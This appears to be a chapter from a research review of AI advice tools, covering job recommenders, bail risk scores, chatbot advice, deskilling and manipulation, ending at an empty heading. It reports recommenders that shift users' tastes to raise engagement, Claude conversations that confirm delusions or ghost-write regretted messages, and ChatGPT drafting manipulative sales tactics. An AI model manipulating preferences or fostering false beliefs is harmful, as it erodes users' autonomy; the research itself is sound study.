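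### Whether job recommendations lead to jobs

Job seekers may overlook occupations that would suit them. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing advice to jobseekers at low cost*, invited job seekers to search for real vacancies once a week for twelve weeks. Half of them used a version of the search site that suggested other occupations. They got 44 per cent more interviews than the rest, but the trial, with about 150 people in each group, was too small to show whether they also got more jobs. Interviews in an unfamiliar occupation might be less likely to lead to an offer.

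The same researchers then ran a trial that measured employment, reported in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022). They worked with a company that supports unemployed people in Greater Manchester. Participants had been out of work for about five years on average, and more than half had a disability. When people in the treatment group entered an occupation on the company's search site, it suggested up to ten others that required similar skills or that people in that occupation often moved into. It also showed them 18 occupations that required no qualifications. The control group used the same site without suggestions.

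The suggestions led the treatment group to include nearly four times as many occupations when they searched this way. They also seem to have led to jobs. After ten months, 16 per cent of the control group had found a job that lasted at least six months, and the suggestions raised that share by 3 to 5 percentage points. They also raised the share of people who had earned £3,415 within nine months, the target the programme used to judge the company's performance, from 8 per cent to about 11 per cent.

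These results cover the 800 people who searched on the site at least once. Leaving out the others is fair, because the two versions of the site looked the same until someone searched. But the evidence is weak, because the results were significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the gains among all 1,394 participants were smaller and could be due to chance. The benefit appeared only among people who had been unemployed for more than 18 months.

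Sweden's public employment service tested recommendations on a much larger scale. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023, *How can AI improve search and matching?*) built a collaborative filter to recommend vacancies and randomly assigned 1.9 million users to see either its recommendations or the usual site. The recommendations increased clicks on recommended vacancies by 44 per cent but total clicks by only 0.4 per cent, so they mostly redirected people's attention.

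Employment rose by 0.65 per cent. If 500 of every 1,000 users would otherwise have had a job, that means about three more people in work. Recommendations were most likely to lead to a job with the recommended employer when they pointed people towards more distant places or different occupations, even though the recommender learned only from clicks and could have simply sent people more of the jobs they already looked at.

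A large trial in France had no such success. *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* reports on 212,277 job seekers, some of whom the researchers encouraged to use Bob Emploi, a website offering personalised advice. Over 18 months, the site neither widened people's searches nor affected their employment. Belot and colleagues think their own suggestions may have worked better because they led directly to vacancies.

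### When everyone gets the same advice

A recommended job, unlike a recommended film, can usually go to only one person. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, measured how much this matters in a trial of everyone then receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark, about 92,000 people. They all had to visit the public employment website at least once a week, which largely avoided the problem that people who choose to use an aid may differ from those who don't.

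Some job seekers saw recommendations of other occupations, some saw the number of vacancies in the occupations they had already chosen, and some saw both. The control group saw only general information about the website. The researchers also gave advice to a larger share of job seekers in some regions than in others.

Where less than half of job seekers received advice, those who did worked and earned 8.5 to 9.5 per cent more over the following year, but where more than three-quarters received it, recipients did no better than the control group. People with similar profiles received similar advice and competed for the same jobs. The advice did not harm job seekers who had not received it, and may have helped them by drawing competitors to other jobs. An ordinary trial that advised a few people in each region would have supported giving the advice to the whole country, but the benefit would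 have disappeared once everyone received it.

Competition between users had little effect in the Swedish trial, possibly because the Swedish site recommended particular vacancies, which differed from person to person, while the Danish site recommended whole occupations.

The Danish trial also shows that advice can help without widening the search. People who saw only vacancy numbers focused more on the occupations they had already chosen, yet their earnings rose about as much as when people received recommendations. People who saw both vacancy numbers and recommendations gained no more than people who saw only one.

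### What a job recommender should aim at

An appealing job is of little use as a recommendation if the person has almost no chance of getting it, and an easy job to get is of little use if they don't want it. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, derive a way to combine the two. Let p be the chance that an application succeeds. Let Δ be how far the job's appeal exceeds the minimum that would make applying worthwhile. This minimum is higher when p is low, because failed applications cost effort and hurt. The value of showing someone the job is

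p × σ × ln(1 + e^(Δ/σ)),

where σ measures how much people's tastes vary in ways the software can't predict. The table applies the formula to three invented jobs, with σ equal to 1.

| Job | Chance of success (p) | Surplus appeal (Δ) | Chance of applying | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 3 | 95% | 0.15 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 73% | 0.39 |
| C | 60% | −1 | 27% | 0.19 |

A recommender that predicts applications would rank A first, and one that predicts success would rank C first, but B helps the job seeker most.

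Bied and colleagues tested several recommenders in two field experiments with the French public employment service. Job seekers responded better to recommendations that took account of both their preferences and their chances of being hired. New algorithms that also learned from past applications attracted many more clicks and applications than the service's existing ones. The researchers estimated that ranking jobs by predicted applications came close to the best possible ranking. The error in the example may therefore be small in practice.

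The standard here was the job seekers' own welfare, which the researchers used the model to infer from job applications. They designed the experiments to compare algorithms, not to measure whether the recommendations got more people into work.

### Risk scores in court

In real courts, unlike in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, the algorithm only advises the judge. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of such advice in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known risk score that uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent one. A formula then recommends either cash bail or release on a signature, without a deposit.

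The trial randomly determined whether the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in each of 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5 per cent when the judge had. But the share of defendants who had to post cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2 per cent without the recommendation and 25.6 per cent with it. Following the algorithm in every case would have meant requiring cash bail in more than a third of them.

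The researchers counted two kinds of mistake. A judge could release someone on a signature who then missed court or committed a crime, or could require cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but the researchers could still compare the two groups because assignment was random.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and H of them would behave well if released on a signature. H is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups. Without recommendations, the judge releases 750 people on a signature; 600 behave well and 150 do not. With recommendations, the judge releases 740; 600 behave well and 140 do not. The number of mistakes is (H − 600) + 150 without recommendations and (H − 600) + 140 with them, so the recommendations prevent ten mistakes, whatever H is.

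In Dane County, the recommendations did not significantly change the number of mistakes for any of the three outcomes. Always following the algorithm would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have required cash from more people who would have behaved well. The data are interim, so the final results could differ. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but some signs that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom the algorithm rated as risky.

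Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

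Judges often overrule such recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in an American city where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation. When they overruled the algorithm, 90 per cent of judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

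According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges who did better were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though such an address predicted little. The study covered only 62 judges, so these patterns are tentative. They suggest that case files contain both useful and misleading information, and that only some judges can tell them apart.

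The Dane County judge did better than the algorithm, while most judges in this city did worse. The two studies involved different courts and measured performance differently, so neither result shows how judges and algorithms compare in general.

Judges also respond to the form of the advice. In Kentucky, they already received risk predictions when a new policy in June 2011 added recommendations based on those predictions. Albright writes that the policy recommended against money bail in some cases. According to McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, judges' decisions changed even though the predictions had not. The Medicare trial found much the same when it added a score to facts people could already see.

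Pressure from voters can make judges follow an algorithm more closely without improving the results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges' decisions soon returned to normal, and defendants' rate of misconduct changed little.

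### Personal advice from a chatbot

Many people now ask chatbots about their health, careers and relationships. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95 per cent returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

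By then, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, to whom the chatbot had made suggestions about hobbies. Among people whose chatbot had personal information about them, 77.7 per cent followed its advice, compared with 73.6 per cent of those whose chatbot did not. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice, and more than 60 per cent followed it when the stakes were high.

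Participants rated their own well-being on standard questionnaires, which the researchers combined into a single score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt worse than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.04). The researchers also looked for harm that an average might hide, and found that about 6 to 8 per cent of people in every group developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, with no clear difference between groups.

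People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The hobby group received the same attention from the same chatbot, so the comparison isolates the effect of discussing a personal problem. Doing so brought no more lasting benefit than a pleasant chat about hobbies. Well-being returned to roughly its original level in both groups, which suggests that neither kind of conversation had much lasting effect, but the trial can't confirm this because every participant talked to the chatbot. It also didn't compare the chatbot with a friend or a counsellor.

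A general measure of well-being may also miss benefits. Someone who follows good advice about a sore knee or a job application may be better off without feeling noticeably happier three weeks later.

The trial tested a single conversation with a model released in May 2024, and a filter replaced messages that seemed harmful. Newer models may give better advice, but greater general ability does not guarantee it. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to rate replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. The raters preferred the advice of both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 to the most popular human replies, but rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on most measures. The study measured how good the advice seemed to these raters, not whether it helped the people who had asked for it.

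### Where advice helped

| Trial | Comparison | Result | Standard of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug plans, California | Links to public resources | Expected costs fell by $94 more | Cost, as the designers calculated it |
| Occupations, Manchester | Same site, no suggestions | 3 to 5 points more in lasting jobs, among those who searched | A job lasting six months |
| Vacancies, Sweden | Same site, no recommendations | Employment up 0.65% | Being employed |
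| Job advice, Denmark | General information | Earnings up 8.5–9.5% where few received it, no gain where most did | Earnings and hours worked |
| Risk scores, Wisconsin | Same judge, no score | No significant change in mistakes | Defendants' behaviour if released |
| Personal advice, UK | Chat about hobbies | No lasting difference | Participants' own reports of well-being |

The share of people who follow advice is a poor guide to how much good it does. In the UK trial, three-quarters of people followed the chatbot's advice and gained nothing measurable over the control group. In the Medicare trial, the recommendations led only about 8 more people in 100 to switch plans. But people who received recommendations and switched chose plans with expected costs $595 lower than if they had stayed, so each changed decision could be worth a lot.

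Advice seems to help most when it gives people useful information they lack. The Medicare tool did calculations few people would do by hand, and the job sites showed people openings they might have missed. The Wisconsin judge already had the defendant's record and could learn things about the case that the score left out. This explanation is only a guess, because the trials differ in many other ways.

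The Manchester suggestions cost almost nothing per extra user. Belot and colleagues compare them with a personal counselling programme for long-term unemployed people in Geneva. The counselling had a similar effect on employment in its first year, but for the first six months it cost about 1,000 Swiss francs a month per extra participant.

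## How repeated use changes preferences and skills

Most of the experiments described so far compared people's decisions with and without an aid, and treated their tastes and abilities as fixed. But someone who uses an aid every day for years may come to want different things, or may get worse at deciding without it. An aid can also teach people something they still know after they stop using it.

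### Why a recommender might change its users' tastes

A recommender could change a user's preferences without anyone intending it. In a hypothetical video app, a user watches 10 minutes a day if shown gardening videos and 6 minutes if shown angry political clips. After ten days of clips, though, the user comes to like them and watches 20 minutes a day. Over 30 days, gardening videos bring in 300 minutes of viewing, while the clips bring in 460 (60 in the first ten days and 400 in the next twenty). A recommender trained to maximise today's viewing will therefore show gardening videos, while one trained to maximise the month's viewing will show the clips.

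Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a model of this process. At each step t, the user has preferences u, and an item x is worth u·x to them. The recommender shows a list, and the user picks item x with a probability proportional to

(share of the list that x takes up) × e^(β u·x).

In the simulation, the user's preferences then shift towards whatever the user expects the recommender to satisfy, but the user also gives some weight to what they enjoy now.

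The number β measures how consistently the user picks the better item. If two equally common items are worth 1 and 0, a user with a β of 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and a user with a β of 4 picks it 98 per cent. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's tastes, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving people towards tastes that made them predictable.

A recommender trained for long-run engagement moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one area. A recommender trained only for immediate engagement moved them in the same direction, but less strongly, so training only for the short term reduces the problem but does not remove it.

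### Testing for unwanted shifts

People's preferences change even without recommendations, so testing a recommender's influence requires a baseline. The ideal baseline would be how a person's preferences would develop if they could consider everything in the catalogue, but nobody can observe that. Carroll and colleagues instead use a recommender that shows items at random, and call the changes that occur under it "natural preference shifts". They value the items each user chose in three ways: by the user's preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had with the random recommender.

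| Recommender trained for | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender had the highest engagement, but judged by their original preferences, its users were choosing things of no value to them. The version in the last row had to do well on all three measures, weighted equally, and its engagement was 30 per cent lower than the unrestricted version's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

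A company would want to run this test before releasing a new recommender. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained software to infer users' changing preferences from records of what they had seen and chosen. A penalised recommender trained on these estimates still scored much higher on the three measures combined than an unpenalised one (15.52 compared with 3.36).

All these users were simulated, and the researchers chose a setting that rewarded manipulation. The random recommender is also an imperfect standard. It shows more of whatever is most common in the catalogue, and someone who hears music at random may never hear enough opera to start liking it. The test could then flag a recommender that had introduced them to opera. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

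Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to what people saw affected their preferences. These include work by Adomavicius and colleagues on anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards a number they have just seen. However, a change in someone's rating does not establish a lasting change in taste. In the Spotify experiment, personalised shelves also changed what people played elsewhere in the app. That could mean their tastes had changed, but someone who finds a good comedy podcast will return to it without liking comedy any more than before. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

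### Scoring a changed taste

Even with perfect data, it would be hard to say whether a change in someone's tastes had done them good. Suppose a year of recommendations turns a jazz fan into a country fan. The new playlists are worse by the listener's old tastes and better by the new ones. Always judging by the old tastes would make every acquired taste a loss, even one that a person took a course to acquire. But if the new tastes were always the standard, any sufficiently thorough change would count as an improvement.

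The usual measures, satisfaction surveys and click records, reflect a person's current tastes, so they favor the new tastes over the old ones. One could instead ask whether the person would accept how their taste changed. The answer depends on what makes a preference authentic, which the next section discusses. Skills are easier to score because a task with a correct answer has the same correct answer before and after repeated use.

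### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

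Before they began using the AI tool, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had learned to look for adenomas themselves. The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to the tool become less motivated and focused when it is off.

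The clinics also became much busier, with examinations rising from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics could take more patients from the waiting list. Hurried doctors might miss more, but the researchers did not record how long each examination took. The patients differed as well. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but the researchers could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were assigned to that group at random.

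The study contains another sign of something besides lost skill. When doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. Yet in a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have had less time, or the drop could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors in them were already doing worse without it.

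*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill only in this Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since followed doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors in the trial. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

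| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. No lasting gain remains after adjustment for differences between patients (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34), although their unadjusted later rate of 36.3 per cent suggests a partial one. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69) is therefore unlikely in this group, though the two studies counted different things and the Norwegian one had no comparison group that never used AI.

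Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Doctors who expect the software to catch what they miss may pay less attention on the days it is off, and become attentive again once they know they won't have it back. A randomised trial could test this by comparing doctors who use AI on some days with doctors who stop using it.

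A loss of skill is also easy to miss while the AI is in use. In the earlier example, a person who followed an AI's advice selectively scored 84.6 per cent. If the person's own accuracy fell from 70 to 60 per cent and nothing else changed, the joint score would fall only to 82.8 per cent. An employer who tracked only the joint score would see a drop of 1.8 percentage points, and would not see the full 10-point loss until the system failed.

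### Learning less when help is cheap

Experiments on beginners measure how much people learn when they can ask an AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Some could consult GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems.

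In the first experiment, people who had been given the AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent in the control group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few practice problems, and the AI could help weak participants solve enough to stay in. The second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, instead screened participants with an unaided test at the start. The AI group then solved 71 per cent and the control group 77 per cent, a smaller but still statistically significant gap. The AI group also skipped more of the final problems, 10 per cent compared with 7, but this difference could be due to chance.

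The way people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less, and nobody's pay depended on getting the problems right. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, too short for anyone to lose a skill they already had, so people more likely missed some practice or lost patience when the help was taken away.

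In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 participants to put six objects in order from a set of clues. In the middle phase, some could give up points to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object, and the number of points required differed between groups. Everyone then worked alone. Compared with the start, people who had had no AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute, those whose help required more points placed 1.66 more, and those whose help required fewer points placed 1.32 more.

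All three groups learned, though cheap help seems to have slowed the learning. The evidence for this slowing is weak, because the difference between cheap help and none was significant only at the 10 per cent level in a one-sided test. Final accuracy was the same in every group, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. In a statistical model of individual progress, the effort people put into solving puzzles themselves predicted how much they improved, but the number of times they asked for help did not.

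### Aids that teach

If people lose skills because they stop practising, an aid that makes them practise should do less harm. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor did less harm. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) also cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which asking learners to explain their reasoning moderately improved learning.

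Some aids help people retain more than they would with an ordinary aid or none. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that guides students in what to ask an AI when they are stuck on a problem. Scores for retained knowledge rose by 1.9 on average among students who used it, compared with 0.3 among those using the baseline system. One student said that with ChatGPT they would have pasted in the whole code and pasted back the response. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which students who used practice questions written by a language model retained 89 per cent of the material, compared with 73 per cent for others.

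Evidence from chess covers years instead of minutes. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), training with chess computers raised players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, by roughly 11 points a year. Under the Elo formula, an 11-point gain raises a player's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 50 to 51.6 per cent. Chess training has two features that are rare in offices: the computer takes the place of the opponent, so players still have to find their own moves, and contests ban computers, so players have a reason to learn.

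A decision aid that teaches its user may make decisions worse at first. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) models an algorithm that chooses which facts a person considers. Suppose a doctor is right 75 per cent of the time using familiar symptoms. With a more informative blood test, the doctor is right 65 per cent of the time for the first 20 patients, while learning to read it, and 85 per cent after that. Showing the blood test leads to more correct decisions overall only if the doctor will see more than 40 patients. Noti and Donahue find that the more weight an algorithm gives to the future, the more it favours informative facts, which improves the person's understanding and accuracy.

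The video app also gained from planning further ahead, but it did so by changing the user in ways that increased viewing time. The doctor's algorithm is rewarded for accurate decisions, so teaching the doctor can increase its reward.

### Five days of advice from a chatbot

People can also come to depend on an aid without losing any skill, by turning to it more readily and to other people less. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For about a third of them, the chatbot had no record of earlier sessions. For another group it had summaries of those sessions, and for the last group it had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

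People felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about 0.6 points in total from the first session to the last. They also came to rate it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. These changes were similar with and without personalisation, except that the two personalised groups were less willing to take advice at the start, and the questionnaire group gradually caught up. In a final test of over-reliance, neither kind of personalisation made people more likely to accept impossible suggestions.

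Personalisation did affect how comfortable people felt asking other humans for advice. People became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts in both the group without personalisation and the group whose chatbot remembered past conversations. People in the questionnaire group remained as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts seems more like a machine and is therefore less able to replace a friend, but they did not test this.

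By the end, participants also found it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. The trial measured changes in real people's attitudes over a week, but it had no equivalent of the random recommender, because every group talked to an AI. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions day after day, or of thinking about one's relationships for a week. A group that discussed the same topics with a person, or wrote about them in a diary, would have helped. The trial also did not measure whether anyone's relationships got better or worse.

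### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of harmful dependence. It treats people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill counts only if people need it to avoid one of these problems, so someone who has GPS is no more disempowered after losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

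A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when Claude confirms a delusion or writes all of someone's romantic messages. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a loose check on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level unless the human rating was "severe".

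About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) showed severe potential for false beliefs. Severe potential for borrowed value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers use 100 million conversations a day as an illustrative figure for a large chatbot. At that volume, the 0.076 per cent rate would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for false beliefs.

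Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent they had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message may not go back and tell the chatbot. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, so, as with changed tastes, asking them whether they were satisfied would not have revealed a problem.

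In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers can use such ratings in training, often through a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would like better. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes gave a higher rating to the reply with more potential to disempower.

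## Whether steering that can be refused respects autonomy

People can usually turn down a recommendation, change a default or stop using a chatbot, even after the software has altered their tastes or skills. Cass Sunstein argues that software can therefore steer people towards better choices and still respect their autonomy. Critics answer that the steering may be hidden, that few people refuse it, that people need practice in choosing, and that years of filtering can change what they want.

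### The argument for choice engines

A choice engine asks people about themselves and what they want, then recommends one or more options. Someone buying a laptop might ask for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours. Sunstein made the case for such tools in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), expanded it in *Brave new world?* (2025) and restated it in *Liberal AI* (2026). The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

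1. People often lack information and have biases, so they make choices that impose costs on their future selves.
2. AI can correct for this person by person.
3. People remain free to decline the help.
4. Choice engines can therefore make people better off while preserving their autonomy.

Cars illustrate the first premise. Sunstein cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues in which buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car that saved them a dollar in fuel, with future savings converted to today's value. Suppose an efficient car costs $1,000 extra and saves $2,000 in fuel. These buyers would value the saving at $320 to $780, so they would reject the car and end up $1,000 worse off. But the evidence is mixed. Other studies found that buyers respond to petrol prices, and that telling people more about fuel economy did not change which cars they chose. Sunstein accepts that researchers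 must show that a bias exists rather than assume it.

The first premise also assumes that neglecting one's future is a mistake. Someone might see the person they will be in twenty years as almost a stranger, whose interests count for less. Sunstein considers this view but assumes that rational people care about their well-being throughout their lives, allowing for the chance of dying and the interest money can earn.

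Some argue for tailoring help to each person because uniform measures often reach the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people who already have self-control, and some people would pay not to receive reports on their home energy use. A measure can therefore improve choices on average and still leave people worse off, if it mostly changes the habits of those who had no problem and makes the rest feel ashamed. Sunstein hopes that AI can direct help to the people who would benefit, although tailoring sometimes gained little in the message trials described earlier.

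The third premise holds only for some choice engines. One that merely lists suitable options need not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one makes options it rates as bad harder to choose, for example by adding extra clicks or an "Are you sure?" message. A highly paternalistic one forbids those options, as the strict shortlists discussed earlier do. Sunstein favours a high degree of freedom, but only as a presumption that could give way where people badly neglect their future. Anyone who thinks people are entitled to make their own mistakes will want firmer protection for that freedom.

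A choice engine could also count harm to others. Suppose car A costs its owner $500 less than car B but emits ten more tons of carbon dioxide. If each ton does $100 of harm, B is better overall by $500, although A is better for the buyer. An engine that labelled B "best for you" would be misleading. Sunstein suggests showing rankings both with and without this harm.

Sunstein concedes several dangers. A choice engine may know too little about its users and give the same advice to everyone of a certain age and income. The AI may share human biases or have new ones. Its designers may want to exploit people's weaknesses instead of correcting them. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it suggested showing customers even more expensive cars first and telling them that only a few were left. He therefore wants legal safeguards, such as restrictions on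 hidden fees and on options that are clearly worse than another one on offer. In *Liberal AI*, he writes that illiberal AI already exists.

### Hidden influence

People can't easily refuse an influence they haven't noticed. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses. People offer reasons and make threats openly, so the other person can take the influence into account. Someone who is being manipulated can't do this, and may act for reasons they would reject if they recognised them.

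On this account, whether a nudge is manipulative depends on whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or helps correct it. The first two examples in the table come from Susser and colleagues, and the third is the German fashion shop trial described earlier.

| Nudge | Easy to notice? | Effect on the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition label | Yes | Corrects it, by helping people compare foods |
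| Healthy food at eye level | Usually not | Exploits it, for the customer's benefit |
| "Don't lose your discount" banner, shown only to loss-averse visitors | The banner is, but not the targeting | Exploits it, for the shop's benefit |

Susser and colleagues think the food display is plausibly manipulative but may still be justified if its benefits outweigh the harm to autonomy.

Yeung doubts that telling people about the steering and asking for their consent works as a remedy online. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. People who agree to share their data have also not thereby agreed to be deceived. Yeung imagines Facebook announcing that its feed favours certain political candidates. Users who objected could leave, but most would never read the announcement. A notice that people did read might also weaken the nudge, for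 example if a cafeteria explained why it puts the salad at the front.

The best reply is that a choice engine can work openly, giving its reasons with the recommendation: "This car costs $1,000 more, but you would save about $2,000 in fuel." The buyer can check the figures and may know something that changes them, such as a plan to drive less. If a nudge works only when people are unaware of it, the designer can leave it out.

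This answers the objection that the steering is secret, but people can still underestimate open influence. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent, and "Sponsored" labels barely protected readers from a persuasive chatbot. A recommendation can also be honest but one-sided if the engine omits the reasons for choosing something else, such as when it shows a car buyer the fuel savings but not the crash-test results.

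Klenk and Hancock (2019) instead argue, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, that a person can be manipulated and still be autonomous. In their example, Cordula uses an app that prompts her to question social expectations and pursue her own goals. She drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon and endorses her new life on reflection. Klenk and Hancock think she is autonomous but feel that the app has manipulated her.

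The example is not decisive, because Cordula knows what the app is for and chose it for that purpose. Susser and colleagues could reply that the app's influence is not hidden and therefore does not manipulate her. Klenk and Hancock make a stronger point when they call for evidence. Even if a company is shown to use covert techniques, researchers would still have to measure how much control its users have lost.

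### A right to refuse that few people use

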